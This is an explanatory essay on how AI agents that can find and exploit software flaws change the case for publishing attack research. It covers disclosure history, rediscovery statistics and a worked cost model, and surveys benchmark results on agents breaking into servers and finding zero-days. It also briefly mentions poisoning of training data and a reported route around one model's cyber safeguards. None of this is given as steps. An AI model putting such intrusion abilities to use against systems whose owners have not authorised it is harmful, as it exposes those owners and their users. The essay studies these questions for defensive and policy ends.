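# AI agents that can break into computer systems: when they change the case for attack research

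## What attack research is and how agents entered it

Attack research, or offensive security research, means finding and demonstrating ways to break into computer systems, usually so that someone can fix them. Researchers publish much of this work because publication has usually helped defenders more than attackers. Language models can now do some of this research as agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. The question is when that ability should change what researchers decide to build and publish.

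### A booking program with a hole in it

Suppose a small firm sells a booking program to five hundred dental clinics. Patients log in to look up their appointments. The program checks that a visitor has logged in but not whose appointments they are requesting, so anyone with an account can read everyone else's. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do. The flaw is a zero-day while the firm doesn't know about it and no fix exists. A short program that uses the flaw to copy the patients' records is an exploit.

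An exploit is much more dangerous than a flaw alone. Schneier (2001), then technical head of the security company Counterpane, traced how the danger changes over a flaw's life. A flaw that nobody knows about does little harm. The danger grows as word spreads, and it jumps when someone writes an exploit, because others can copy the finished tool for free and use it without understanding it. The danger falls when the maker issues a fix, or patch, but never to zero. Some of the five hundred clinics will install the corrected booking program the same day, others in the spring, and a few never. For clinics that haven't installed it, the flaw is now a known vulnerability, which any attacker can read about. The patch window is the time between a fix or an announcement becoming public and users having protection. Schneier's term, the "window of exposure", is broader and covers all the danger a flaw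 causes from its discovery onwards.

One of the clinics might also hire somebody to break in and report what worked. This is a penetration test, and the owner's permission separates it from a crime. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes it from a vulnerability assessment, which is usually automated and only lists weaknesses. A penetration tester explores by hand and exploits the weaknesses they find.

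Most testers apply what researchers have already found rather than discover new kinds of flaw. Happe (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, describes much of the job as matching patterns. More than 90% of the world's thousand largest companies manage their log-ins with the same Microsoft product, so a bad configuration found at one client is worth looking for at the next. Happe thinks this reliance on patterns is a large part of why language models turned out to be good at the work.

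### Whom to tell, and when

A well-meaning person who finds the flaw in the booking program has to decide whom to tell. Under full disclosure, the finder makes all the details public at once. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the firm privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Software makers mostly prefer coordinated disclosure, while finders' views range between the two, according to Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2010 statement of the company's policy.

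The dispute began with a system that kept flaws secret. From 1988 a clearing house called CERT, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), collected reports of flaws, checked them and alerted the software makers. It published the flaws only once a fix was ready, so makers had no reason to hurry. Schneier writes that some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and that many flaws stayed open for years.

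In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability without CERT editing it first. According to *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of 1990s hackers, supporters wanted administrators to be able to check their own systems against methods that attackers already knew. Opponents said the list armed attackers and that the pressure it put on software makers amounted to extortion. Microsoft took the most abuse. When a developer released a tool in 1997 that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, the company denied that this showed a security flaw. Five years later, after many embarrassments, Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring hackers.

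The case for publishing is mainly about incentives. In a later essay, Schneier points out that a flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the maker, so the maker will treat it as a publicity problem, and publishing the flaw makes that problem urgent. In the example, the patients lose their privacy, while the firm only has to pay for a repair it would rather put off.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, made the opposing case in 2001. He called the publication of flaws "information anarchy" and listed Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that appeared after researchers had demonstrated the flaws they exploited. The usual reply is that somebody else may independently discover the same flaw, or may already have done so, in which case secrecy protects nobody.

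Schneier concluded that full disclosure had helped much more than it hurt. This was an experienced practitioner's judgment of about eight years, not a measurement, and it depended on the conditions of those years, especially vendors who would not act without public pressure. He still thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to hand out exploits that anyone could run, though he admitted that the line was hard to draw. The password-breaking program L0phtCrack, for example, began as a hacker's tool, and its makers later sold it to network administrators for testing their own passwords.

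Most of the field settled on giving the maker a head start. In 2001 CERT allowed 45 days and Microsoft was proposing 30. People called this "responsible disclosure" but disagreed about what the phrase meant. According to Microsoft, most makers took it to mean that the finder tells only the maker until a patch is out, which lets the maker control the timing. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives the phrase nearly the opposite meaning, in which the finder announces a date and the maker is expected to adapt.

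In June 2010 a Google engineer, Tavis Ormandy, published a Windows flaw and demonstration code four days after telling Microsoft about it, as eWeek's *Microsoft to Disclose Third Party Vulnerabilities* recounts. The following month Microsoft began to call its approach "coordinated" rather than "responsible" disclosure, and accepted that details might come out before a patch if attacks were already under way. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* prefers the newer word for a similar reason. Software makers call it irresponsible to publish a flaw before there is a patch, while the people who find flaws call it irresponsible to patch slowly, so the word "responsible" only repeats the disagreement. Schneier accepts the compromise but thinks it works only as long as researchers can still threaten full disclosure.

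### What an agent adds to a scanner

Attack research developed around tools that do what a person sets them to do. A scanner such as Nessus compares a system with a list of known weaknesses, so it would miss the flaw in the booking program before anyone had reported it. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs and records what breaks. It would also miss the flaw, because the booking program keeps running normally while it shows one patient another patient's appointments. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made exploits, and a person chooses which one to use and what to target.

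An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model takes one action, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action. On the booking site, it might log in, read the page that comes back, and then test a different account, move to another part of the program, or abandon the idea. Nobody writes this sequence beforehand, and a second run may go differently. An agent therefore differs from a self-spreading program like Code Red, which ran without its author but repeated the same attack on every machine it reached.

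Happe and colleagues argue that agents make it hard to predict what the tool will do, what its effects will be, and who will be able to use it, all at once. Earlier tools had raised each of these problems separately. A fuzzer's discoveries are unpredictable, but it only reports them. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but somebody had chosen which exploits it contained, and the user still chose the target. In their view, the older tools were tolerable because a limit on one of these three things made up for a weaker limit on another, and agents weaken all three limits.

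That argument is conceptual, and one could dispute the claim that no earlier class of tool was like this, but two of its practical consequences seem hard to dispute. First, a researcher might release a scaffold that is harmless with the models available at the time, and somebody could later connect a stronger model to it without changing any of the researcher's code. Second, the author of an agent that looks for flaws in general has no particular firm to warn and no patch to wait for, unlike the person who found the booking flaw, who knows exactly which firm to warn.

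### From advice to agents, 2023 to 2026

Few people expected this to happen soon. Happe recalls that academic, industry and government experts, in a survey first posted in 2021, judged AI too immature to carry out attacks without human supervision. Happe and colleagues divide the developments after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 into three stages.

In 2023 language models mostly gave advice. A person described the situation, the model suggested a step, and the person carried it out and typed in the result. PentestGPT, published that August, worked this way. The researchers found that the models had enough hacking knowledge but lost track of long tasks, so they gave the model a branching to-do list. A few experiments had already given models more independence. In July, Happe's group connected a model to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and let it try to gain administrator rights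 by itself.

The second stage, in 2024 and 2025, came from function calling, a feature that lets models operate other programs directly. Connecting models to those programs had been tedious and was now easy, so the number of published agents grew quickly. In February 2024 Fang and colleagues showed that agents could find and exploit vulnerabilities in websites on their own. That November Google disclosed the first real-world flaw found by its agent Big Sleep, in the database software SQLite. Google had also begun using language models to write the preparatory code that fuzzers need, so the models helped the older tools as well as competing with them.

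Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made the agents more capable. By early 2025, researchers were testing the agents on whole company networks instead of single machines. Reliability was still poor. When the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, most of his hundred runs missed it. Happe and colleagues judged the best research prototypes of this period to be as capable as junior penetration testers.

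In the third stage, general models caught up with specialized ones. Developers had trained some models for security, but they seldom released them, and the released ones often could not operate tools. The agents Happe reviewed therefore ran on ordinary commercial models, which improved sharply from about November 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not trained specifically for security. The company reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and it restricted access to the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable abilities, the same month. By then Amazon was selling autonomous penetration tests as a cloud service.

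So the ability to attack computer systems came with products that people buy for writing and programming. This makes it awkward to regulate as a weapon, which is roughly how governments had tried to regulate attack tools a decade earlier.

### The Wassenaar dispute

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on which military and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that after the Arab Spring, Western companies were found to have sold surveillance software to repressive governments, and in 2013 Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its lists. The definition covered software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and either extracts data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems that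 generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

The target was spyware, but the description also covered much attack research. The version that the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015 explicitly included penetration-testing products and unpublished research on exploiting vulnerabilities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital-rights group, objected that researchers prove a flaw is real with the same tools that others use to develop a zero-day for sale, and that the only difference is the price.

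Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, listed the parts of his own work that the rule would affect. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so under export law even a private technical conversation with them could count as an export. The rule would also cover the sealed environments in which defenders study captured malware, and the deliberately flawed programs that teachers set as exercises. His most interesting objection was that defenders depend on automation because they have to protect whole organisations, so a control on automated tools would favour attackers.

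The department received almost 300 comments on the proposal, according to its history in the Federal Register (2022). The United States dropped the proposal and tried to renegotiate the international text, failing in 2016 and succeeding in December 2017. The new wording focused on software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. American rules based on that wording took effect in March 2022, a little over eight years after the original decision.

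These export controls are much narrower. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), guidance from the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, explains that they don't cover published tools or exploits themselves. For items they do cover, a broad exception removes the need for a licence in most cases, but it doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's authorisation. After eight years of drafting, the rules therefore rely partly on the owner's authorisation, which is also what separates a penetration test from a break-in. Exporters can apply this test when they know their customer, but it is much harder to apply to a model with millions of users.

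On June 12th 2026 the department used export controls again, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and citing a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that this was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later. The people it had barred included cyber defenders working for America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

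## The costs and benefits of publishing an attack

Researchers who publish attacks usually rely on four claims: flaws exist whether or not anybody looks for them, other people can find the same flaws, makers fix the flaws that researchers show them, and other programmers learn from the mistake. With the booking program, any patient could already read other patients' records, a thief might have noticed next, the firm will now repair the program, and people who write similar programs will check for the same error.

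Critics dispute each claim. The hardest dispute to settle is whether somebody else would have found the flaw, because nobody can directly measure how likely that is.

### Flaws that nobody knows about

Software almost certainly contains flaws whether or not anyone publishes an attack. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites an estimate of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, or a tenth to a hundredth of that after a thorough review. Only some bugs are security flaws, but large programs have millions of lines.

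A flaw that nobody knows about may do no harm. Rescorla used this point to argue against routine disclosure in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, and the maker announces it together with a fix. Attacks start that day, because attackers learn from the announcement where to look, and they continue until users have patched or attackers have moved on. If an attacker finds the flaw instead, secret attacks continue until a victim notices. The maker then announces a fix, and public attacks follow as before.

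Call the loss from secret attacks S, the loss from public attacks P, and the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw r. Publishing costs P for certain. Silence costs nothing if no attacker ever finds the flaw, and S + P if one does. So publishing reduces the expected loss only if

r × (S + P) > P

Rescorla made the formula favour publication by treating every rediscovery as hostile, although another well-meaning researcher might find the flaw first. Even so, if r, the chance of rediscovery, is close to zero, publishing always does more harm than staying silent. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the researcher who publishes it causes all the attacks that follow.

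### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla had no records of how often flaws are rediscovered, so he estimated it from the rate at which new flaws are found. If a program has a limited number of flaws and researchers are using them up, they should find new ones less often as the program ages, and any given flaw has a fair chance of being found again. If they keep finding new flaws at the same rate, the supply is practically endless and two people will rarely find the same one.

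In "Is finding security holes a good idea?", Eric Rescorla examined the flaws that a public database listed for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. He found no reliable slowdown in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline.

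Rescorla then assumed, for the sake of argument, that attackers eventually find every flaw. Most people would still rather suffer a loss later than now, a preference economists express as a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, he calculated, an attacker's discovery would have to do about 12% more damage than a researcher's announcement to justify announcing the flaw today. At 12% a year, it would have to do about 52% more. He doubted that it would do even 12% more, because attackers who use a flaw widely get noticed, by one estimate within about a month, whereas many users take much longer to patch.

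This step looks doubtful for careful attackers. Arnold Reinhold objected in a mailing-list thread, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), that organised criminals and hostile governments were probably saving up flaws for later use. Ablon and Bogart's study gives him some support. They examined records from a private group of exploit developers, covering more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the underlying flaws became public. None of the developers they interviewed thought a customer had revealed an exploit by using it, although customers told them little about how they used the exploits.

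Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) disputed r in the same thread. He said that in his long experience, the bugs he found were correlated with the bugs other people found. Rescorla agreed that how often people independently rediscover bugs was an open question and needed more study.

The following year, Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for actual cases of rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins. The bulletins sometimes credit several people with the same flaw, and Ozment checked whether they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) were reported independently by at least two people. This is probably an undercount, since a second report could only appear while Microsoft was still preparing the patch. Patches rarely took more than seven months, though one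 took 758 days.

Ozment also repeated the ageing test on OpenBSD, an operating system whose public code history let him trace each flaw to the day a programmer wrote it. Two statistical models fitted the 39 flaws, and both implied that the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. The sample was small, and Rescorla pointed out to him that models without any decline might fit just as well. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter later followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence of a decline, though a slower one than Ozment had first estimated. Rescorla's "no depletion" case is therefore wrong for at least one program. This doesn't settle the matter for Windows, because OpenBSD's developers care about security far more than most, and Ozment had chosen the system because it was likely to show a decline.

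Two larger attempts to measure rediscovery came out in 2017, with different results. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed under 1% of the private group's flaws after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% over the whole fourteen years. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records and counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. They found an overall rate of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on just two duplicates. In Chrome and Android, where they could see the timing, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

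These are the corrected figures. In the first version of the paper, some of the Chrome "duplicates" were reports that Google's automatic testing system or a single person had filed twice. Removing them and cleaning up the Firefox data lowered both browsers' rates by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues still count a flaw as a duplicate if Google's system and an outsider each found it, which seems right, because attackers can run automatic tests too.

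The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different groups. Herr and colleagues studied people who report flaws to software makers and often search the same popular programs at the same time with similar tools. The RAND figure covers flaws held by specialists who, Ablon and Bogart suggest, look for different things and use different methods. Their count also misses anyone who found one of the flaws and kept quiet. The formula depends on the chance that an attacker finds a particular flaw, which nobody has measured. An average is a poor guide to a case like the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which went unnoticed for more than two years before Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

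Ozment wrote that his examples disproved the assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. They do, but that alone does not justify publication. If r, the probability of rediscovery, is 12.7%, an attacker's discovery must do about eight times as much damage as a researcher's announcement before the formula favours announcing. If r is 5.7%, it must do more than seventeen times as much.

Researchers use a looser version of the same defence when they say that another group will soon publish if they don't. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think this shouldn't count, because every group could say it about every other group. They think a researcher should ask which decision the whole field should make, and then make that decision.

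### Whether anybody can fix it

Publishing an attack seems to make software firms act. Ozment cites work by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication made firms release patches sooner and made them more likely to release one at all. It also led to more attacks. Rescorla knew of no good evidence that embarrassment leads firms to write more secure software. Both can be true, since a firm can patch one flaw quickly without taking more care over its next program.

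A fix also helps only if somebody can apply it, and *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) makes this the main test of when to publish. Nicholas Carlini, who attacks machine-learning systems for a living, wrote the essay after Ben Zhao criticised him on a public chat server. Zhao is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago whose defences Carlini had broken. Carlini understood Zhao to be accusing him of not caring about improving security.

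Carlini arranges flaws by how easy they are to repair. A website flaw is at the easy end because the owner can fix it once, on their own machines, and nobody is at risk afterwards, so the finder should report it and wait. In Rescorla's terms, P is then close to zero because there are no late patchers. A break in AES or RSA, the encryption methods that much of the internet depends on, would be at the hard end. A new method would protect new messages, but anyone who had saved the old ones could read them. Carlini would publish such a break immediately, because each day of waiting lets more people send messages that they wrongly think are secret.

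He followed this rule with several of his own attacks. He found a way to copy part of a language model behind ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI changed its service before he published. Someone else had found the same attack independently and published it a week after he did. He gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing another attack, on ChatGPT's training data. He and his colleagues showed that an outsider could plant malicious images in the data developers use to train models, an attack called data poisoning, for under a hundred dollars. They told the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks before the paper came out.

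When Carlini breaks a new scheme for sharing private data in encrypted form, he publishes as soon as he can. Such schemes start with no users, and a delay might let someone use a broken one to release sensitive data, which would then stay readable permanently. He applied the same reasoning to Glaze, Zhao's tool for altering artists' pictures so that models can't usefully train on them, because artists can't recall pictures that other people have already downloaded. He sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but saw no point in waiting for a patch.

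Carlini's oldest case is the worst fit for the rule that a flaw nobody can fix should be published at once. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrolment system that could have let him withdraw other students from the university. He calls the flaw very patchable, but the people who built the system had left long ago and nobody remained who could patch it. He kept quiet for four years because attackers could have used the flaw at once, students had no choice about using the system, and no other university was going to adopt it, so a warning would have helped only attackers.

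So how easily a flaw can be fixed seems to be a proxy for whether the people who hear the warning can act on it, by repairing the system, switching to another one, or no longer trusting it with new data. This broader test applies to both the enrolment system and the encryption schemes.

The Glaze case also shows who loses from quick disclosure. The news that Glaze didn't work helped artists who hadn't yet posted their pictures a good deal, but it did nothing for those who had already posted pictures with Glaze. Carlini answers that the damage to this second group was already done, since anyone could save the pictures and wait for an attack. That holds only if somebody else would have found the attack, so the argument again depends on r. He describes the Glaze attack as quite simple, which makes rediscovery likely. The argument would be weaker for a very difficult attack.

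### Who learns from it

Carlini found about a hundred flaws in web applications in the early 2010s but didn't write about most of them. The developers fixed them, and nobody would have learned anything from another example of a familiar mistake. For his first research paper, he and his future doctoral adviser examined Chrome extensions and found that more than half were vulnerable, which affected millions of users. They reported the individual flaws and then published the paper, because developers would keep making the same kinds of mistakes until someone explained them. Similarly, he published the poisoning work because no single dataset owner could fix the general problem.

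Ariel Waissbein had put much the same objection to Rescorla twenty years earlier. He argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and builds a theory that leads to lasting solutions. Rescorla largely concedes this in his paper. He says that research into new classes of flaw, automatic ways of finding flaws, and defences may well be worthwhile, and that his argument is mainly about publishing more examples of known classes. On that narrower question, Carlini's habits are close to Rescorla's advice. The real disagreement is over the routine finds that fill most security bulletins.

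Attackers can also learn from a published attack. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Attackers with no skill can't use it, and very skilled ones would have worked it out alone. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researcher includes. An idea without code helps fairly expert attackers, while a finished exploit also helps people with hardly any skill.

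How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people will now work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. These conditions are favorable for ordinary software, because makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs now update themselves. Rescorla was writing when patching was slower, and he expected automatic updates to strengthen the case for disclosure.

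Shevlane and Dafoe use mechanical locks as a contrasting case. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where fixes are much cheaper.

Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers were borrowing their arguments about publication from software disclosure, as both OpenAI and its critics did when the company held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. But models that write convincing text or imitate voices can be used to exploit people's ordinary trust in each other. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A software patch can't stop people from recognising their boss by his voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively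 conclude that publishing harms security more often in AI research than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

Attacking agents belong partly to AI research and partly to computer security, because AI researchers build them and they attack ordinary software. A flaw that an agent finds is as easy to patch as any other, and the arguments for telling the software's maker still apply. But an agent can also let more people use a published attack, if it turns a written description into a working exploit for someone who couldn't have written one. Whether to publish the agent itself is a separate decision from whether to publish the flaws it finds.

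### A worked example

The following figures are invented and cover a single year. If an attacker rediscovers a certain flaw during that year, users of the affected system lose $1 million from the secret attacks and the public ones that follow. If the finder publishes the flaw and a fix now, users who patch late lose a total of $200,000.

If publishing an attack costs $200,000 and the rediscovery of an unpublished attack costs $1 million, publishing is cheaper than silence when the chance of rediscovery is above 20%. The expected cost of silence is $100,000 at a 10% chance of rediscovery and $300,000 at a 30% chance.

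If agents can turn an announcement into attacks before most users have installed the fix, and the loss to late patchers rises to $500,000, the break-even chance becomes 50%.

| Chance of rediscovery in the year | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice if publishing costs $200,000 | Cheaper choice if publishing costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | Silence | Silence |
| 20% | $200,000 | Equal | Silence |
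| 30% | $300,000 | Publishing | Silence |
| 50% | $500,000 | Publishing | Equal |
| 70% | $700,000 | Publishing | Publishing |

A researcher who was right to publish when the chance of rediscovery was 30% would now do better to stay silent, if nothing else had changed. But agents also search for flaws, so that chance won't stay at 30%. Valdis Kletnieks calculated how repeated attempts raise the chance of finding a flaw, in a message that Rescorla (2004) answers in *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*, a thread on a network operators' mailing list. If each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw, a hundred independent attempts will find it about 39% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a thousand attempts will find it more than 99% of the time, and software can make a thousand attempts far more easily than people can.

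Runs of the same model aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower. A model that cannot recognise some kind of flaw will probably still miss it on the thousandth run. But when an agent has already found a flaw, this dependence makes rediscovery more likely. Ozment listed similar tools among the likely reasons for rediscovery, and an attacker with the same model has a tool that has already found the flaw once. A researcher whose agent found a flaw in an afternoon should assume a much higher r than the averages from 2017.

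The 50% figure also depends on holding the attacker's damage at $1 million. In Rescorla's formula, that sum already includes the damage from public attacks, because a flaw that attackers discover usually becomes public eventually. If agents add $300,000 to the damage from public attacks, they add it in both cases, so the total rises to $1.3 million and the break-even chance is about 38%, still nearly twice the original 20%.

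The one-year limit also makes silence look better than it is. An unpublished flaw is still there in the second year, and a 13% yearly chance of rediscovery adds up to about 50% over five years. Publishing harms people who patch late only once. The example also assigns no value to what other programmers learn from publication.

Of these figures, defenders have the most control over the late patchers' loss. Rescorla noted in 2004 that disclosure looks worse when attackers build tools faster and better when users patch faster. If automatic updates cut the original $200,000 loss to $50,000, the loss from public attacks after an attacker's discovery would also fall by $150,000. That discovery would then cost $850,000, and publishing would be the cheaper choice at any chance of rediscovery above about 6%.

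## What an agent must be able to do

An agent that "can hack" may be able to do any of four things. With the booking program, it could exploit a known vulnerability by reading the firm's announcement and getting into a clinic that hasn't installed the fix. It could find a new vulnerability by noticing the missing check before anybody has reported it. It could develop an exploit by writing a program that uses the missing check to copy the records reliably. And it could complete an intrusion by moving from one foothold, such as a receptionist's computer, through the rest of the clinic's network to whatever the attacker wanted.

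An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. The booking flaw is easy to overlook but trivial to exploit once somebody has noticed it. An automatic tool can trigger many memory errors in web browsers, but only a specialist can get more than a crash out of them. An agent that writes excellent exploits may still fail to find its way through a company's network.

A score alone doesn't show how autonomous an agent is, because autonomy depends on how much a person still does. An expert may have chosen the target, supplied the program's code and thrown away nine bad answers out of ten. So for each result below, it matters what the agent received, how many tries it had, whether the target's defences were on, and whether the model still had its safeguards, the trained refusals and filters meant to stop misuse.

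### Using a flaw that is already public

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 known vulnerabilities in real software. A GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one without the descriptions. GPT-3.5, the open-source models and the ordinary security tools in the comparison exploited none. The sample was small, but the difference between 13 and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was early evidence that a published description helps an agent a great deal.

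*CyberGym* (2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent gets a written description of a flaw and the program's code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In June 2025 the best combination of model and scaffold scored about 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 66.6%, according to Natural 20's *Anthropic says its new AI model is too dangerous to release*, and its successor Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, which compiled the published scores, warns against reading them as a single ranking. Mythos Preview had one try at each of the 1,507 tasks, while the original results cover a sample of 300. Still, the choice of sample probably doesn't explain such a large rise in ten months.

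Triggering a flaw usually just crashes the program, so CyberGym measures only the start of an attack. It is also becoming less useful for telling the best models apart, because it is getting too easy for them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored near the maximum on many of them, which hid a large difference in their ability to write exploits.

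Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, came closer to a real break-in. They built 300 servers around 30 publicly known vulnerabilities, each of which lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside either one or three with no known flaws. The agent received the server's address and some standard tools, including Metasploit, and had to work out the rest within about 40 minutes or 40 steps. One success in three tries at a server was enough.

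The 19 models broke into between 10.7% and 69.3% of the servers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 68%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 53.3%. Adding more safe services made little difference. Models that scored higher on a benchmark of general ability also tended to break into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others, where 1 would be a perfect match.

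The term "autonomous penetration" somewhat overstates what this study measured. The agents had Metasploit's ready-made exploits, so much of the task was recognising the right one and operating it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, exploited a flaw that became public about three months after its training data ended, because it found the matching exploit in Metasploit. That ability would help an attacker, but someone else had written the exploit. The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, which makes them weaker evidence than 300 unrelated targets. Each test also ended once the agent controlled one machine. However, the newest model in the study dates from December 2025, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

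### Finding new flaws

The largest body of evidence on finding new flaws comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the model, that Mythos Preview had found nearly all of its zero-days without human steering. One, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automatic testing tools had run five million times.

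Ozment and Schechter had found that the supply of undiscovered flaws in OpenBSD was shrinking. A shrinking supply can still contain old flaws, so the new discovery doesn't refute them. But their statistics describe the flaws people found with the tools of the time, and an agent that searches differently may find flaws that those people would have kept missing.

According to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by May 22nd. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

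Counts like these are only as reliable as the checking behind them, and Anthropic gives enough detail to judge that checking for open-source software. The model went through more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it fairly often overstated the severity.

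Anthropic extrapolates from this to nearly 3,900 serious flaws in the projects it had scanned. That assumes the unexamined reports are as likely to be correct as the examined ones, which is plausible but depends on how the reviewers chose which reports to examine first. The percentages also don't apply to the roughly 17,000 reports of less serious flaws, and they don't measure how many flaws the model missed.

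Far fewer of these flaws had been fixed. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects, including some it sent unchecked because the maintainers preferred that, and the projects had patched 75. The company points out that most of the usual 90 days for a fix remained and that some projects patch flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't design patches fast enough.

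The agent can read the code of open-source projects, but attackers on commercial products often can't read the code and don't know in advance that there is anything to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the attack abilities of AI models, describes a test closer to that situation. Irregular gave OpenAI's model 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared routes in. Some challenges required finding a new flaw, while others required using a known one in a realistic setting. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

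Along the way, GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine (the part that runs the programs in web pages), and an up-to-date mobile device. An app with permission only to read text messages could use the mobile flaw to change or delete them.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on the hard challenges (17%) than on the easy ones (14%). Evidently people's predictions of difficulty don't match how hard the challenges are for these models, so the zero at the Elite level is a poor guide to how soon a later model will solve an Elite challenge.

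### Turning a flaw into a working exploit

A crash shows that a flaw exists but doesn't show that an attacker could use it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was its ability to exploit flaws, more than its ability to find them. The model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

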